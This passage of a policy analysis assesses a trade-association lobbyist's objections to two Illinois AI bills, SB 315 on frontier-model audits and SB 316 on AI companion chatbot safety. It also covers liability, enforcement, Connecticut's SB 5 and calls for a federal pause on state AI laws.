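The study was her most constructive idea, because it could have shown lawmakers how many firms were qualified to do the audits and what the audits would cost. Delaying the audit requirement until the results were in is harder to defend, because few firms will train auditors for a requirement that may never take effect. Illinois could have kept the 2028 date and let the state agency postpone it if too few auditors were available, which would have met most of her concern.

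The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 on 27 May, the day after her testimony. The Senate had passed it by 52 to 5 the week before, with all five opposing votes from Republicans. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Bos's letter came very late to change anything, and the Act's audit section is the same as in the version the Senate passed.

No audit is due until 2028, so her claim that companies cannot comply is still untested. In July Latham & Watkins advised developers to start looking for auditors immediately, and suggested that firms with experience in fields such as cybersecurity auditing might develop the necessary expertise in time. This advice suggests that its lawyers don't think the duty is impossible to meet, though it doesn't guarantee that enough firms will be ready.

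### SB 316 and AI companions

SB 316 dealt with AI companions, chatbots designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship with a user. The bill's sponsor, Senator Laura Ellman, argued that companies market them as "emotional supports and trusted confidants" although they can fail people in a crisis, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ellman advances AI companion safety bill to protect youth and vulnerable users*.

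The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* would require an AI companion to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The companion would have to tell users at the start, and every three hours afterward, that they are not talking to a human. Operators would also have to take reasonable steps to keep sexual material from users they know are minors.

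Bos (2026) discusses none of these duties in *Illinois SB 316, the Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*. Her objections concern who the bill covers, how a company knows a user's age, and who can sue.

Bos argues that the bill's definition of "AI companion" would cover workplace software, such as a productivity app that learns a user's preferences. But a product meets the definition only if it is designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The app in her example does only the first of these, so it would not be covered. The bill also exempts bots designed and marketed mainly for business uses such as customer service and productivity.

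Another trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had made much the same argument five days earlier. Its letter, *Comments on Illinois SB 316* (2026), lists nearly the same services as Bos, in the same order. Unlike Bos, CCIA acknowledges that the bill has exemptions and asks for more. Associations often share talking points, so it's unclear who wrote the list first.

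A harder case would be a general-purpose assistant that remembers a user's troubles and asks how they are feeling. Its maker might deny that the assistant was designed to simulate a relationship, and a court might disagree. Bos's argument about scope would have been stronger with this example.

Under SB 316, an operator may know that a user is a minor from the age on the account, something said in a chat, or an age it has assigned for marketing. Bos says this "mandates more invasive data collection". But the bill expressly does not require operators to collect anything new, and it counts only information they already have. As with the Rhode Island bill on "known children", a company could reduce its legal exposure by holding less information about users' ages.

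Her worry still has some merit. A teenager might mention homework in one of thousands of chats, and a cautious company might check everyone's age rather than argue later about what it knew. It could also apply the protections for minors to every user, but adults would then lose access to some lawful material.

Section 30 preserves other legal remedies, including the right to sue over defective products under product liability law. Bos calls it "among the most problematic provisions in the bill" and argues that it would expose companies to "unlimited liability" for behaviour they could not foresee.

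Section 30 of SB 316 would preserve existing claims without creating new ones, so anyone who can sue over a chatbot today could do so with or without the bill. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), for example, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot go ahead without any such statute. Section 30 would remove a possible defence, that a company which obeys the new rules should be safe from other lawsuits. Bos could reasonably ask for that protection, but she presents its absence as an extra burden.

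She might have had a better argument about the bill's definition of an AI companion as a "product", since whether software counts as one is disputed in product liability cases. The definition applies only within the Act, but a plaintiff could still cite it as a sign of what lawmakers thought.

Her account of the law is also too pessimistic. She writes that companies that invest in safety would get "no liability reduction", but safer chatbots should injure fewer people and so lead to fewer claims, and courts judging a design often consider whether a safer one was feasible. Liability without proof of carelessness also does not "invert" the basic principles of this area of law, because Illinois courts have applied it to defective products since the 1960s.

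Her strongest objection concerns enforcement. The attorney general and the State's Attorney of any of Illinois's 102 counties could enforce SB 316, and people who suffered actual damage could sue. Prosecutors might well interpret phrases such as "reasonable measures" differently. Lawmakers had a simpler model in SB 315, which left enforcement to the attorney general alone. CCIA asked for SB 316 to limit enforcement in the same way, whereas Bos asked lawmakers to reject the whole bill.

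Her letter to a House committee also ends by mistakenly urging "the Senate" to reject SB 316, which the Senate had already passed. It is unclear whether the House ever passed the bill.

Connecticut has gone further than Illinois's SB 316, which would have regulated what AI companions do but let minors keep using them. Duball and White report in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law that bars under-18s from using AI companions. It also covers automated employment decisions and requires frontier developers to let employees report risks anonymously. NetChoice submitted testimony on SB 5 as well.

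### A federal pause on state laws

NetChoice would rather states passed no such laws for now, and has called for a federal pause on them. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year pause in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump later warned states not to regulate AI, but six months after that Illinois and other states were doing so (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

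This is the association's position, but Bos did not ask for a pause in either Illinois letter. Her argument against SB 315 even depends on states continuing to have different rules, since she warns that developers will leave for more welcoming states.

The usual argument for a pause is that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. That is a serious problem for chatbot laws, where Illinois and Connecticut chose quite different approaches, but less so for laws on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws share so much that they amount to a national standard in practice, though differences remain, including the audit. OpenAI has said it would prefer federal rules, but it was willing to support states that coordinated with each other.

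Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's if the emergency management agency finds it equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the federal standard must require third-party audits at least as strict as Illinois's. An executive order that President Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins thinks federal rules could qualify if they added audits, incident reporting and risk assessments.
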